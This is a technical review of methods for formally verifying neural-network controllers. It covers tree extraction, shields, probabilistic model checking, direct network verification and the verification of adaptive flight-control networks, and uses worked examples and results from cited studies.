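In a larger network, the tree first tests whether each hidden unit is on or off. Once these are all known, every score is a linear formula, and the remaining tests compare scores. The algorithm adds a test only if both outcomes are possible for the states that reach that point. Chang and colleagues call the result a "soft" decision tree, but each state follows a single path, as in an ordinary tree with linear tests.

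The difficulty is size. For $n$ inputs, $m$ actions and $h$ hidden layers of $w$ units each, their upper bound on the number of nodes is proportional to

$$2^m\left(\frac{w^n}{n!}\right)^h.$$

This bound on tree size is about 117,000 for a cart-pole network with two hidden layers of eight units, and about 2 trillion with 64 units per layer. The actual trees can be much smaller, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs and layers.

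Chang and colleagues converted each of their small test networks into an exact tree in less than a minute. For mountain car, verifying the trees was up to 21 times as fast as verifying the networks, but for cart-pole it was at most twice as fast. The cart-pole comparison covered 25 steps, or half a second. When they put a whole cart-pole run into one formula, they could not verify any controller beyond ten steps within 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours). A proof about an exact tree also holds for the network, but the tree can still be too hard to verify.

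The equivalence also assumes exact arithmetic. A computer rounds its results, so the network and the tree could choose different actions in states extremely close to a boundary.

Shortening an exact rule set usually makes it inexact. *NN2Rules* (2022) turns classifier networks into rule lists with 100% fidelity. On a dataset about adults' incomes, a shorter list with only some of the rules had 99.2% fidelity. That may be enough for an explanation, but a safety proof for the shorter list does not automatically hold for the network. Checking afterwards whether two controllers are equivalent can also be hard. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), deciding whether a single tree is equivalent to a given tree ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

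### Bounding the difference in every state

A safety proof for the rules can also hold for the network when their outputs differ. If the network's output is always within some distance $\delta$ of the rules' output, a verifier can treat the difference as a disturbance. A proof that the rules are safe under every disturbance of up to $\delta$ then also proves that the network is safe.

In the one-variable example from the previous section, the controller moves 0.3 to the right if $x\le0$ and 0.3 to the left otherwise. Suppose a network's move is always within 0.1 of the controller's for positions between −0.4 and 0.5. Every permitted run starts in that interval, and no such move leads out of it, so the network is safe. This holds even if the two controllers differ at every step, and however much they differ outside the interval.

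*NeuroDiff* (2020) computes bounds of this kind for two networks. It takes a box of inputs and a tolerance, and bounds how far corresponding units can differ, layer by layer. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) uses zonotopes to enclose the difference. It can also prove that two networks always give the highest score to the same output, which is the comparison that matters for controllers that choose between separate actions. Both methods compare two networks, so using them here would first require expressing the rules as a network.

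A bound on the difference between the rule's and the network's moves is too large to be useful if they switch actions at slightly different positions. If the rule changes direction at 0 and the network at 0.02, their moves differ by 0.6 between those positions, although both controllers are safe. A verifier that allowed a disturbance of 0.6 everywhere could not prove safety.

A better approach is to prove that a whole range of actions is safe and then show that the network stays within it. In the example, any move of up to 0.3 in either direction is safe if the position is within 0.3 of the centre. Further out, any move of up to 0.6 towards the centre is safe. A network that moves by 0.3 and changes direction at 0.02 satisfies both conditions.

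*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies this idea to a car. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The verified controller allows a range of accelerations, and the network chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. The paper proves that the verified controller allows every transition of the network-based controller. But the model of the network-based controller includes the verified controller's safety checks, so the result covers a particular trained network only if its choices always pass those checks.

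Some methods give a bound that holds with a certain probability. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (2024) computes the probability that a network and a tree ensemble disagree within a small region. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) instead bounds the error in predicting the outcome of a whole run, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. The prediction has to be within $\delta$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This avoids multiplying an error by the number of steps. But the probability refers to a chosen distribution of conditions, and the bound may fail under the most dangerous ones.

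### Running the network behind a shield

Zhu and colleagues keep the network and use the program as a shield, a verified component that overrides the network when necessary. Their proof provides an inductive invariant, which the program never leaves. At every step, the shield

1. uses the environment model to predict the next state if the network's action goes ahead;
2. allows the action if the predicted state is inside the invariant;
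3. otherwise takes the program's action.

Every run starts inside the invariant. The network's action is allowed only if it keeps the system there, and the program's action always does. The combination is therefore always safe if the model of the system is correct.

This argument requires no assumption about the network, so it would hold even for a network that chose actions at random. Fidelity affects only how often the shield has to intervene.

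In one test, a pendulum had to stay within 23° of upright. The network alone failed in 60 of 1,000 runs. With the shield it never failed, and the shield intervened in only 65 of 5 million decisions. The shielded network also reached a steady state faster than the program alone, averaging 44 steps compared with 59.

The shield performed less well on an oscillator with 18 state variables, where it intervened 93,703 times and increased the running time by 21%. About a quarter of these interventions were unnecessary because the network's action would have been safe. A more complicated invariant can include more of the safe states and so reduce unnecessary interventions, but it takes longer to check. For the self-driving car, raising the degree of the polynomial from 4 to 8 reduced interventions by 4% and increased the overhead from 7% to 27%.

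The main weakness is the environment model, which the shield uses in its proof and in every prediction. Zhu and colleagues advance the equations of motion in short straight-line steps, and they acknowledge that this can be inaccurate for highly nonlinear systems. Their method can include disturbances with known limits, but they propose estimating those limits by fitting a normal distribution to observations. A normal distribution has no limits, so a rare disturbance could exceed the estimate and invalidate the proof.

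A change in the system also requires a new proof. When Zhu and colleagues made the pole in cart-pole 0.15 metres longer, a network trained on the old pole failed in 3 of 1,000 runs. They built a new shield in four minutes, and it prevented all three failures with eight interventions. But someone has to notice the change and update the model before a new shield can be built.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) says that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small, discrete problems. Zhu and colleagues tested continuous systems with up to 18 variables, but only in simulation.

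### Probabilistic model checking

When the specification is a probability bound, a probabilistic model checker can calculate the probability for a model with finitely many states. Once the controller is fixed, the model is a Markov chain, in which the current state determines the probability of each possible next state. Engineers write the specification in a formal language such as PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). For example,

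$$P_{\le 0.01}\,[\mathrm{F}\ \textit{collision}]$$

requires the probability of ever having a collision to be at most 1%.

For a limited horizon, the calculation works backwards. Let $x_k(s)$ be the probability of a collision within $k$ steps from state $s$. It is 1 if a collision has already happened. Otherwise $x_0(s)=0$ and

$$x_k(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,x_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $P(s,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$.

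Suppose two drones are either apart or close. If they are apart, they become close with probability 0.1 at each step. If they are close, they collide with probability 0.01, stay close with probability 0.04 and otherwise separate. If they start close, the probability of a collision within one step is 0.01. If they start apart, it is 0 within one step, $0.1\times0.01=0.001$ within two steps and about 17% within 200 steps.

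*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method back to the 1980s and includes an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that used models with more than 10 billion states. Models this large are feasible when they have a regular structure that the software can store compactly.

If the system has finitely many states, it may be possible to check the network without extracting rules. *COOL-MC* (2026) describes a tool that starts from the initial state, runs the network to get its action, adds the possible next states to the model, and repeats this for each of them. The resulting Markov chain contains the network's own decisions, so the check doesn't need to account for differences between the network and a set of extracted rules.

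*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) extended this approach to several networks that take turns. In a game with three agents on a 4-by-4 grid, the chain had 199 states, and the probability of a collision was 0.36, which took 47 seconds to calculate. A full Pokémon battle was too large to check in 24 hours. If a network chooses actions at random, the method replaces it with one that always takes the most probable action, so the result may not hold for the original network.

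### Checking transfer by simulation in the drone study

Farooq and Iqbal chose trees because they believe tools that query the network directly work only for single agents. Gross's work shows that such tools can also work for multiple agents that take turns, but Farooq and Iqbal's drones move simultaneously and exchange messages.

In Farooq and Iqbal's task, three, five or seven drones search a 20-by-20 grid for three fixed targets. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell, and sends one of 128 messages to nearby drones. The main results are for five drones, each with its own tree of about 1,800 tests. These trees use quantities that the researchers designed by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target. Trees that used only the drones' raw observations had a fidelity of 78.2%.

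Their software translates each tree into the input language of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. PRISM needs finitely many states, so the translation uses whole numbers throughout. For example, the test "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12", which is equivalent on a grid.

A model of the whole team would be too large, so Farooq and Iqbal check the drones in pairs. There are 10 pairs for five drones and 21 for seven. If the collision probability for each pair is right, the probability that at least one pair collides is at most the sum of these probabilities.

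PRISM's results satisfied 16 of the 18 specifications, including all five for safety. The probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The two failures were in performance. The drones found all three targets in 43.8% of runs instead of the required 50%, and divided up their roles less often than required.

These results depend on two approximations that could make the drones look safer than they are. In the first, Farooq and Iqbal represent the other drones, whose movements affect each pair, by random movements with probabilities estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. They group the situations into 48 types by region of the grid, number of neighbours and distance, although the categories they list would give 192. A dangerous situation that is rare within its type has little effect on the estimate.

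The second approximation adds random noise to the trees, which is meant to account for places where the tree and the network disagree. At each leaf, the model takes the tree's action with a probability estimated from test data, 0.94 on average, and otherwise takes a random alternative. But the network's deviations need not be random. If it always makes the same wrong move when two drones approach a corner, the model will underestimate the danger. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that either approximation is conservative, meaning sure to err on the side of caution.

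Their estimate of the worst possible error contradicts their conclusion. For seven drones, they calculate a 0.41% probability of a collision. They put the error for each pair at no more than 0.08 percentage points, which adds up to $21\times0.08=1.68$ points across all pairs. They write that the total stays well below the 1% limit, but it would be 2.09%. For five drones, the same calculation gives 1.1%, which is also over the limit. The 0.08 figure is not a proved maximum either, because it comes from a single test in which they halved the data used to estimate the other drones' behaviour.

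Farooq and Iqbal rely instead on simulating the original networks. They ran 10,000 episodes with five drones and compared six of the 18 properties with PRISM's results:

| Property | Trees, PRISM | Networks, simulated | Difference, points | Margin of error (95%), points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A collision occurs | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | 0.26 |
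| All drones keep their distance | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| At least one target found | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| All targets found | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | 0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | 0.68 |

The networks and the trees differ by at most 0.6 points on the three safety properties, and the networks did slightly better on all six. This is encouraging, but all three safety differences exceed the margins of error, though only barely for collisions, so Farooq and Iqbal are wrong to say that they lie within them. Farooq and Iqbal did not simulate the other two safety properties, which concern deadlock and staying in contact.

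Farooq and Iqbal say the match on safety is close because only 7% of the disagreements occur in states where another drone is within two cells. But with five drones and a 2.1% disagreement rate, a full 200-step run still has about 1.5 such disagreements, and any of them could matter.

The simulation is good evidence about the networks even without the trees. A collision rate of 0.2% in 10,000 episodes is so far below 1% that chance is an unlikely explanation. The result applies only to the simulated grid and to the starting positions tested, which Farooq and Iqbal describe as uniformly random. They presumably kept the drones apart at the start, since at least two of five drones placed independently would share a cell in about 2.5% of cases.

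They also suggest replacing each estimated probability with a range and calculating the worst case. They expect this to raise the collision bound to about 0.8%, but they have not done the calculation. Using ranges would address the uncertainty about the other drones, but a proof for the networks would still need a bound on how much they differ from the trees.

Simulation is much less informative about very rare failures. Bak and Tran found that the original aircraft networks, without rounding, could cause near-collisions even with perfect sensors. They then tested whether random simulation would have revealed this, using 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 failures on average. When their relative altitude was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. The highest drone speed in any failure across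 those 150 million changing-altitude encounters was 343 feet per second, whereas Bak and Tran's verification method found a failure at 964 feet per second.

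## Why not verify the network directly?

Verifying the network directly is the simplest way to avoid a gap between the rules and the network. Engineers can then install the network they trained and keep its performance. They also don't have to estimate the rules' fidelity, which led to a useless bound for Farooq and Iqbal's drones, or build an exact tree that may be too large to verify.

Direct verification still leaves some gaps. The proof depends on an environment model, as a proof about rules does. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that rounding can also change a verdict when an output lies extremely close to a limit. These gaps are usually much smaller than the gap between a network and a tree that disagrees with it in 2% of states.

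### The 2018 comparison

Speed used to be the main argument against direct verification. Bastani and colleagues tested this argument in Atari Pong by measuring local robustness (how far the state can change before the controller's action might change) at five random states.

For a tree, this only requires finding the nearest state in each leaf that has a different action. When the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right and is turning outward at 0.1 radians per second, the two-test cart-pole tree from earlier pushes right. The nearest state with $\theta\le0.01$ is 0.04 away and the nearest with $\omega<0$ is 0.1 away, so the action can't change unless a reading is off by at least 0.04.

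Verifying a 769-node decision tree for Pong took just under 2.9 seconds per state. Reluplex, a solver for networks made of ReLU units, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds to check a network on four of five states, and had produced no answer for the fifth after an hour.

The tree came from a network that plays from images, but Reluplex was tested on a separate network trained on seven variables that describe the game. The times therefore don't show how much extraction speeds up the verification of a given network. But Reluplex had the easier task, since it only had to find each distance to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree. The tree was probably much easier to check with the tools of 2018, but those tools are now out of date.

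### Bounding a network's outputs

Modern verifiers compute limits on a network's outputs for a whole region of inputs. If the weighted sum $z$ inside a ReLU unit lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, two straight lines enclose the unit's output:

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

The verifier combines these lines layer by layer and adjusts $\alpha$ to get the tightest result. Consider a network that computes $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 2. The lines give

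$$y\le\frac{x+1}{2}+\frac{1-x}{2}=1,$$

which is exact, because they preserve the relation between the two units.

If the limits are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem and bounds each part separately, a procedure called branch and bound. It can divide the input region or split on whether a unit is on or off. In the example, $y=x$ when the first unit is on and $y=-x$ when it is off. A network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of on and off, but with good limits the verifier can settle huge numbers of them at once.

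The progress is clearest on the networks from ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system that Bak and Tran studied. The competition included 186 questions about 45 of these networks, which have 300 units each. Early attempts to answer them took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, three tools answered all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per question. The tools proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since all three tools could use graphics processors.

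The field is also growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams, and 11 took part in 2026. The 2026 runner-up was Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool. Larger networks remain difficult, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled only 80% of the questions about two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters.

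The verifiers can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope tools will eventually have to produce proofs that other software can check. A verifier that pushes boxes through a tree is a much simpler program, so it should be easier to get right.

Network verifiers can express only a limited range of properties, which *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists as a current challenge. A new version of the competition's specification language, released in 2026, allows nonlinear conditions and properties that involve several networks.

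Output bounds describe only a single decision, so even if every ACAS Xu property had been true, this would not have proved that aircraft stay apart.

### Following the closed loop

To cover a whole run, a verifier has to bound the network and the environment together. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write each step as

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\delta\,\big(F(x_t)+B\,\pi(x_t)+\epsilon_t\big),$$

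where $F$ describes how the system changes without control, $B$ how the network's output $\pi(x_t)$ acts on it, $\epsilon_t$ a bounded disturbance, and $\delta$ the length of the step. Their tool, CLIPPER, also encloses $F$ between linear limits, so that it can treat the whole run as one large network.

By default, CLIPPER encloses the states at each step in a box, which loses precision in the way described earlier for trees. If the boxes are too loose, it instead expresses the limits on later states as linear functions of the starting state and the disturbances, which preserves relations between steps. It can also split the range of a state variable partway through a run. In two tests, this splitting gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, with the same number of pieces.

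Akinwande and colleagues compared six tools on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 steps. CLIPPER proved the specification in six of the eight problems where it holds. It took half a second on a cruise control problem with six variables and 50 steps, and 865 seconds on a navigation task with four variables and 30 steps. CORA, which uses zonotopes, proved five, but it produced the smallest final set more often than CLIPPER and was faster on both navigation tasks.

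None of the tools could prove the specification for a quadrotor with 12 variables or a spacecraft docking task with only four, so the number of variables doesn't fully determine the difficulty. The experiments modeled continuous motion in discrete steps, so the proofs don't rule out violations between steps.

### Certificates for unlimited time

With a certificate, such as a barrier or Lyapunov function, a verifier doesn't have to follow the run step by step. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how to train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. A learner fits this network to the required conditions at a sample of states, and a solver then searches the whole state space for a state that violates them. If the solver finds one, the learner adds it to the sample and refits the network. If the solver proves that there is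 none, the certificate is valid everywhere, not just at the sampled states.

The one-variable controller from earlier, which moves 0.3 towards the centre, shows the loop with an interval in place of a neural network. Suppose the learner first proposes the starting interval [−0.2, 0.5] as an invariant. The solver finds that the controller moves from 0.05 to −0.25, outside the interval. The learner then proposes [−0.3, 0.5]. From every position in this interval, the controller stays inside it, and the whole interval is safe, so the proof is complete.

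Certificates don't require a finite graph of the state space, so they may avoid some of the memory growth that limits predicate abstraction. But failing to find a certificate doesn't show that a system is unsafe, because a safe system may need a certificate of a different form. Abate also describes an acute need for methods that scale better. One alternative omits the solver and uses the training samples to calculate a statistical guarantee, which is weaker than a proof.

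Ordinary network verifiers can now check some certificates. One set of 12 questions in the 2026 competition combined a safety certificate, a controller and the dynamics into a single network. The control tasks had two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues knew of no way to verify the stability of a network controller except checking the state space piece by piece. Another 80 questions concerned Lyapunov functions for a network that flies a two-dimensional quadrotor. Two tools answered all of them, with time limits that averaged under half a minute. These questions model the quadrotor's dynamics with a small network trained to approximate the real equations, so the results don't apply to the real quadrotor unless someone bounds the approximation error.

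### Starting from a safe strategy

For some systems, engineers have already proved that a whole range of actions is safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) calls such a range a control envelope. Differential dynamic logic is the formal language of KeYmaera X, the theorem prover mentioned earlier.

Suppose a car is closing in at 10 metres per second on a car that keeps a constant speed, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The follower needs 10 metres to match the other car's speed. If the follower coasts for a second before braking, it needs another 10 metres, so coasting is safe only if the gap is more than 20 metres. The envelope contains conditions like this for coasting and accelerating, and it always allows full braking. A proof in the logic shows that a car that follows the envelope never crashes, however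 long the trip lasts.

The remaining question is whether the network follows the envelope in every state $s$ in the invariant $I$ of that proof:

$$\forall s\in I:\;\pi(s)\in\text{Envelope}(s).$$

If it does, the network is also safe for unlimited time. Whether it does is a question about single decisions, so a verifier can answer it by bounding the network's outputs. The KeYmaera X car study in the previous section didn't check the trained network this way.

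Stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, which divides the nonlinear question into linear ones and uses exact reasoning to check possible counterexamples. They proved some vertical aircraft-avoidance scenarios safe for unlimited time. For unsafe scenarios, Mosaic found all the regions in which the network violates the specification. Engineers can use these regions to retrain the network or to decide where a backup controller should take over.

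### Running the network in every state

For systems with finitely many states, COOL-MC builds a Markov chain from the network's choices and never has to analyse the weights. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) points out that this chain can be much smaller than the full model, because it leaves out states that those choices never lead to.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) uses COOL-MC to check small networks whose weights were written by a language model. In one task, a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid has to complete two jobs and, until then, must never carry a passenger while it has fewer than 4 units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then edited the weights to match a list of optimal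 actions. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0 because the few remaining errors violated it, which the original errors had not done. Given the result of the check, the language model edited the weights again and restored the probability to 1.

The largest model in this work has 16,496 states. The method also requires a network without memory that always chooses the same action in a given state. *COOL-MC* suggests using a small, simplified model to debug networks trained in larger or continuous environments. This can reveal faults, but a proof about the small model doesn't apply to the larger environment.

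### Choosing a route

The table compares these methods with extracted trees. The sizes come from the experiments described in this report and are not fixed limits.

| Route | Size | Horizon | Main limit on precision | What a failure provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output bounds | Millions of parameters, with some questions unsolved | One decision | Units that may be on or off | An input with a wrong output |
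| Closed-loop reachability | 6 continuous variables | 50 steps | Sets that grow over time | Often only "inconclusive" |
| Learned certificate | 2–6 variables | Unlimited | The form of the certificate | A state that violates its conditions |
| Control envelope | Systems with a known safe strategy | Unlimited | An envelope that is too strict | All regions where the network leaves the envelope |
| Network run in every state | 16,496 states | Unlimited | Rounding only, within the model | The probability of failure |
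| Extracted tree | 6 continuous variables | 30 control periods, or unlimited for simpler systems | Sets that cross rule boundaries | A run, and the rules it used |

Extracted trees have no clear advantage in system size or horizon. Chang and colleagues' comparison of networks with their exact trees is the closest thing to a fair test of speed. The trees had a large advantage for mountain car but a much smaller one for cart-pole.

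Trees have a clearer advantage over networks when a failure needs to be fixed. To correct their toy Pong tree, Bastani and colleagues traced the missed ball to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, then added one test at the top of the tree. A counterexample for a network shows a bad decision but not which weights to change, so the network is usually retrained. The taxi network shows that a language model can sometimes edit weights successfully, but it had only two hidden layers of 32 units.

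If engineers intend to install the network, direct verification is now the better first choice. Running the network in every state is best for systems with a few thousand discrete states, especially when the specification is a probability. A control envelope suits systems such as cruise control, where engineers already know a safe strategy and the guarantee must hold for trips of any length. For other continuous systems with a few variables and reliable equations, reachability suits short tasks and certificates suit systems that run indefinitely. Output bounds are most useful for large networks when the requirement concerns one decision at a time.

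A tree is the better choice if it performs well enough to be used in place of the network and if people need to read or correct it. It is also worth trying as a replacement if verifying the network directly is inconclusive.

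## What can rules diagnose in a controller that keeps adapting?

All the methods so far assume that the controller stops changing before anyone verifies it. An adaptive controller keeps changing in use, which helps when the system it controls changes. For example, an aircraft that loses part of a control surface responds differently to the same commands, and a controller that learns the new response may keep it flyable. NASA tested this idea on a modified F-15 fighter in the early 2000s, and researchers extracted rules from the aircraft's adaptive network to see whether the rules could help verify the network.

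### The F-15's adaptive network

Engineers could imitate damage to the F-15 with its canards, extra control surfaces in front of the wings. Neural networks estimated the aircraft's aerodynamic derivatives, which describe, for example, how strongly the nose pitches when the angle of attack changes. A fixed network supplied baseline values. A second, the dynamic cell structure (DCS) network, kept learning during flight, and SpaceNews reported that the team had evaluated it in the air. According to Tech Briefs, the control law used these derivatives and recalculated its gains in real time. A bad estimate could therefore cause a bad command, although the network didn't choose any actions.

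A DCS network divides its inputs into cells. Each cell has a reference point, and an input belongs to the cell whose point is nearest. During learning, the nearest point moves part of the way towards each new input, and the neighbouring points move too. The network also adds cells as its errors accumulate, according to another Tech Briefs article.

Suppose a controller has one input variable and two cells, with reference points at 0 and 1, so the border is at 0.5. An input of 0.4 might pull the first point to 0.04. If the second point stays at 1, the border moves to 0.52, and an input of 0.51 moves from the second cell to the first.

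### One rule per cell

Darrah, Taylor and Skias (2004), in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, turned each cell into an interval rule:

1. Train the network and record the cell that each input belongs to.
2. Collect all the inputs that belong to the same cell.
3. Find the smallest and largest value of each input variable in the cell, and join these ranges with AND to form the condition.
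4. Find the ranges of the outputs in the same way to form the conclusion.

They applied this to data from an F-15 flight simulator. The system had five DCS networks, each for a different group of derivatives. This is the first rule from the network for pitching, with rounded numbers:

```
IF    Mach number      is between  0.739 and 0.774
AND   altitude         is between 20,271 and 21,234
AND   angle of attack  is between  2.151 and 2.462
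AND   sideslip angle   is between −0.079 and 0.004
THEN  cma              is between  0.346 and 0.409
      cmdc             is between −0.003 and 0.003
      cmds and cmq     are 0
```

Here cma is the effect of the angle of attack on the pitching moment. The other three outputs are also pitching derivatives, presumably for the canards, the tail surfaces and the pitch rate.

The rule's four input ranges are useful for diagnosis because they also identify states to which the rule doesn't apply. The network produces an estimate even for an input unlike anything in its training data, because some reference point is always nearest. For example, an aircraft at Mach 0.75 and an altitude of 19,500 matches none of the three rules that Darrah and colleagues printed. If no other rule covers that combination, the network's estimate there is an extrapolation.

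### Faults that the rules can reveal

The simplest check is to compare the rules with the input ranges in the project's requirements. If a rule extends beyond those ranges, the network has learned from conditions outside the expected flight envelope. Darrah and colleagues expected that some of the simulated failures might cause this.

Another possible fault is a bad initial cell. If the software starts the first two reference points at zero, they can distort the cells around them. An aircraft in flight never has a Mach number or altitude of zero, so Darrah and colleagues recommend investigating any rule whose range includes zero for either variable. But they take the ranges from recorded inputs, so a misplaced reference point may not appear in any rule. Printing each cell's reference point beside its rule would be a more reliable check.

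Rules for neighbouring cells can also reveal abrupt changes in the output, which matter because the derivatives should change smoothly during flight. These are the ranges in the three printed rules:

| Cell | cma | cmdc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.346 to 0.409 | −0.003 to 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.406 to 0.478 | 0.003 to 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.274 to 0.405 | 0.008 to 0.017 |

The values of cmdc rise steadily, and each range starts about where the previous one ends. For cma, the ranges of cells 2 and 3 almost meet at 0.405. This is consistent with either a smooth change or a jump of 0.2 at the border, because a range doesn't show where in the cell each value occurs. The rules can therefore identify a border worth testing, but they can't prove that the output is smooth.

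All three rules give zeros for cmds and cmq. If the adaptive network learns only corrections to the baseline, the zeros may mean that no correction was needed, but if it is meant to learn the full derivatives, they would suggest a serious fault. An engineer would have to check the design to find out which the network is meant to learn.

Darrah and colleagues describe these checks as possible uses of the rules. They don't report finding a fault in the F-15's network this way.

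### How closely the rules match the network

To measure fidelity, Darrah and colleagues used the Iris dataset, a standard collection of measurements from 150 flowers of three species. They trained on four-fifths of the flowers, tested on the rest, and repeated this until every flower had been in a test set. The rules and the network agreed on 82% of the flowers. The flight rules have no corresponding figure because Darrah and colleagues were still working out how to measure the accuracy of rules with continuous outputs.

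One cause of disagreement is that the cells aren't box-shaped. If two cells have reference points at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the border between them is the diagonal $x+y=1$. The inputs (0.9, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.9) both belong to the first cell, so its box also contains (0.9, 0.9), which belongs to the second. Elsarrar (2019) notes that the boxes can overlap for this reason in *Rule Extraction and Insertion to Improve the Performance*, a dissertation on DCS networks. The procedure also records each input's cell during training, while the reference points are still moving, so some records may be out of date by the end.

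A later geometric method avoids this error and agrees with a trained DCS network in every case. Exact agreement is possible because the border between any two cells is a linear test, like the tests in an oblique tree. According to Elsarrar, however, people can't easily understand the exact rules, which work like a fixed network. The boxes are therefore more useful for spotting suspicious behaviour, which engineers can then check on the network itself, although a proof would need the exact rules.

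### A rule set is a snapshot

Even exact rules describe the network only as it was when they were extracted. In the two-cell example, a single new input made the old rule wrong at 0.51.

Continued adaptation conflicts with the usual way of certifying aircraft software. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues explain in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that software in service must behave as it did in testing. An adaptive system would do so if it always had the same inputs and starting values, but a pilot may have to restart it mid-flight, and it could then settle on different parameters.

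Jacklin and colleagues also describe how good control can interfere with learning. When a controller works well, its commands hardly change, so the learning algorithm may start to fit sensor noise. Its estimates then tend towards zero. Rules extracted before take-off would not show this. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a 2016 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues found that civil aviation had not yet used adaptive systems.

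Darrah and colleagues suggest repeating the extraction to follow how the network changes. An engineer could match each cell with its earlier version and look for new cells, shifted conditions and changed outputs. Derivatives that shrink towards zero during an uneventful flight would be a clear warning. Each extraction should use only recent inputs, because a range based on the whole flight can widen but never narrow. The method still can't detect changes between extractions, and the network may change at every step.

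Verifying every snapshot separately wouldn't be enough either. Suppose one rule set keeps a position within 0.6 of the centre and its replacement is safe only from positions within 0.3. If the switch happens at 0.5, the replacement's proof doesn't apply. Switching between two stabilising controllers can also make the system unstable. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) points out this problem and derives conditions on when to switch that keep the system stable after any number of updates.

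### Updates that need no new proof

Some changes to a controller can't break a property that already holds. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, from around 2000, Gordon identified such changes for agents whose plans are finite-state machines. In each state, a plan permits certain actions, and the actions of all the agents determine the next state.

The main example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. An invariance property forbids a combination of actions, such as a rover delivering samples while the lander transmits to Earth. A response property requires one action to be followed eventually by another. For example, if the far rover delivers samples, the lander must eventually receive some.

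Let $L(S)$ be the set of all action sequences that plan $S$ permits. If the lander's transmitter breaks and it deletes "transmit" from its plan, the new plan $S'$ permits nothing that the old one didn't:

$$L(S')\subseteq L(S).$$

Every sequence in $L(S)$ satisfies the property, so every sequence in $L(S')$ does too. The table summarises Gordon's results for changes to a single plan.

| Change to the plan | Invariance | Response |
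|---|---|---|
| Delete an action or transition, or narrow its condition | Preserved | Preserved |
| Move a condition to another existing transition from the same state, or make the agent stay in that state | Preserved | May fail |
| Add an action or transition, or widen its condition | May fail | May fail |

The middle row differs because the agent may now stay in one state forever and never produce the required response. Deletion can also leave a plan that permits no sequences. Such a plan satisfies every property but is useless, so the agent has to check for this.

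If a change might break a property, the agent verifies the plan again. Gordon's incremental algorithms recheck only what the change could have affected, and in the best case, one ran half a billion times as fast as verifying the whole plan from scratch. If the check fails, the agent uses the counterexample to choose a different change.

These results are less helpful for a decision tree with one action per leaf. Changing "push left" to "push right" deletes one action but adds another, so the tree needs a new check. The results suit a control envelope better, because a controller can learn to choose among the actions it permits without a new proof.

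*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies a similar idea to the weights of a neural network. For each state they consider, engineers first list the actions that could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. The method then finds a range for each weight such that the network chooses a safe action in every listed state, whatever values the weights take within their ranges. After each learning step, it moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest limit.

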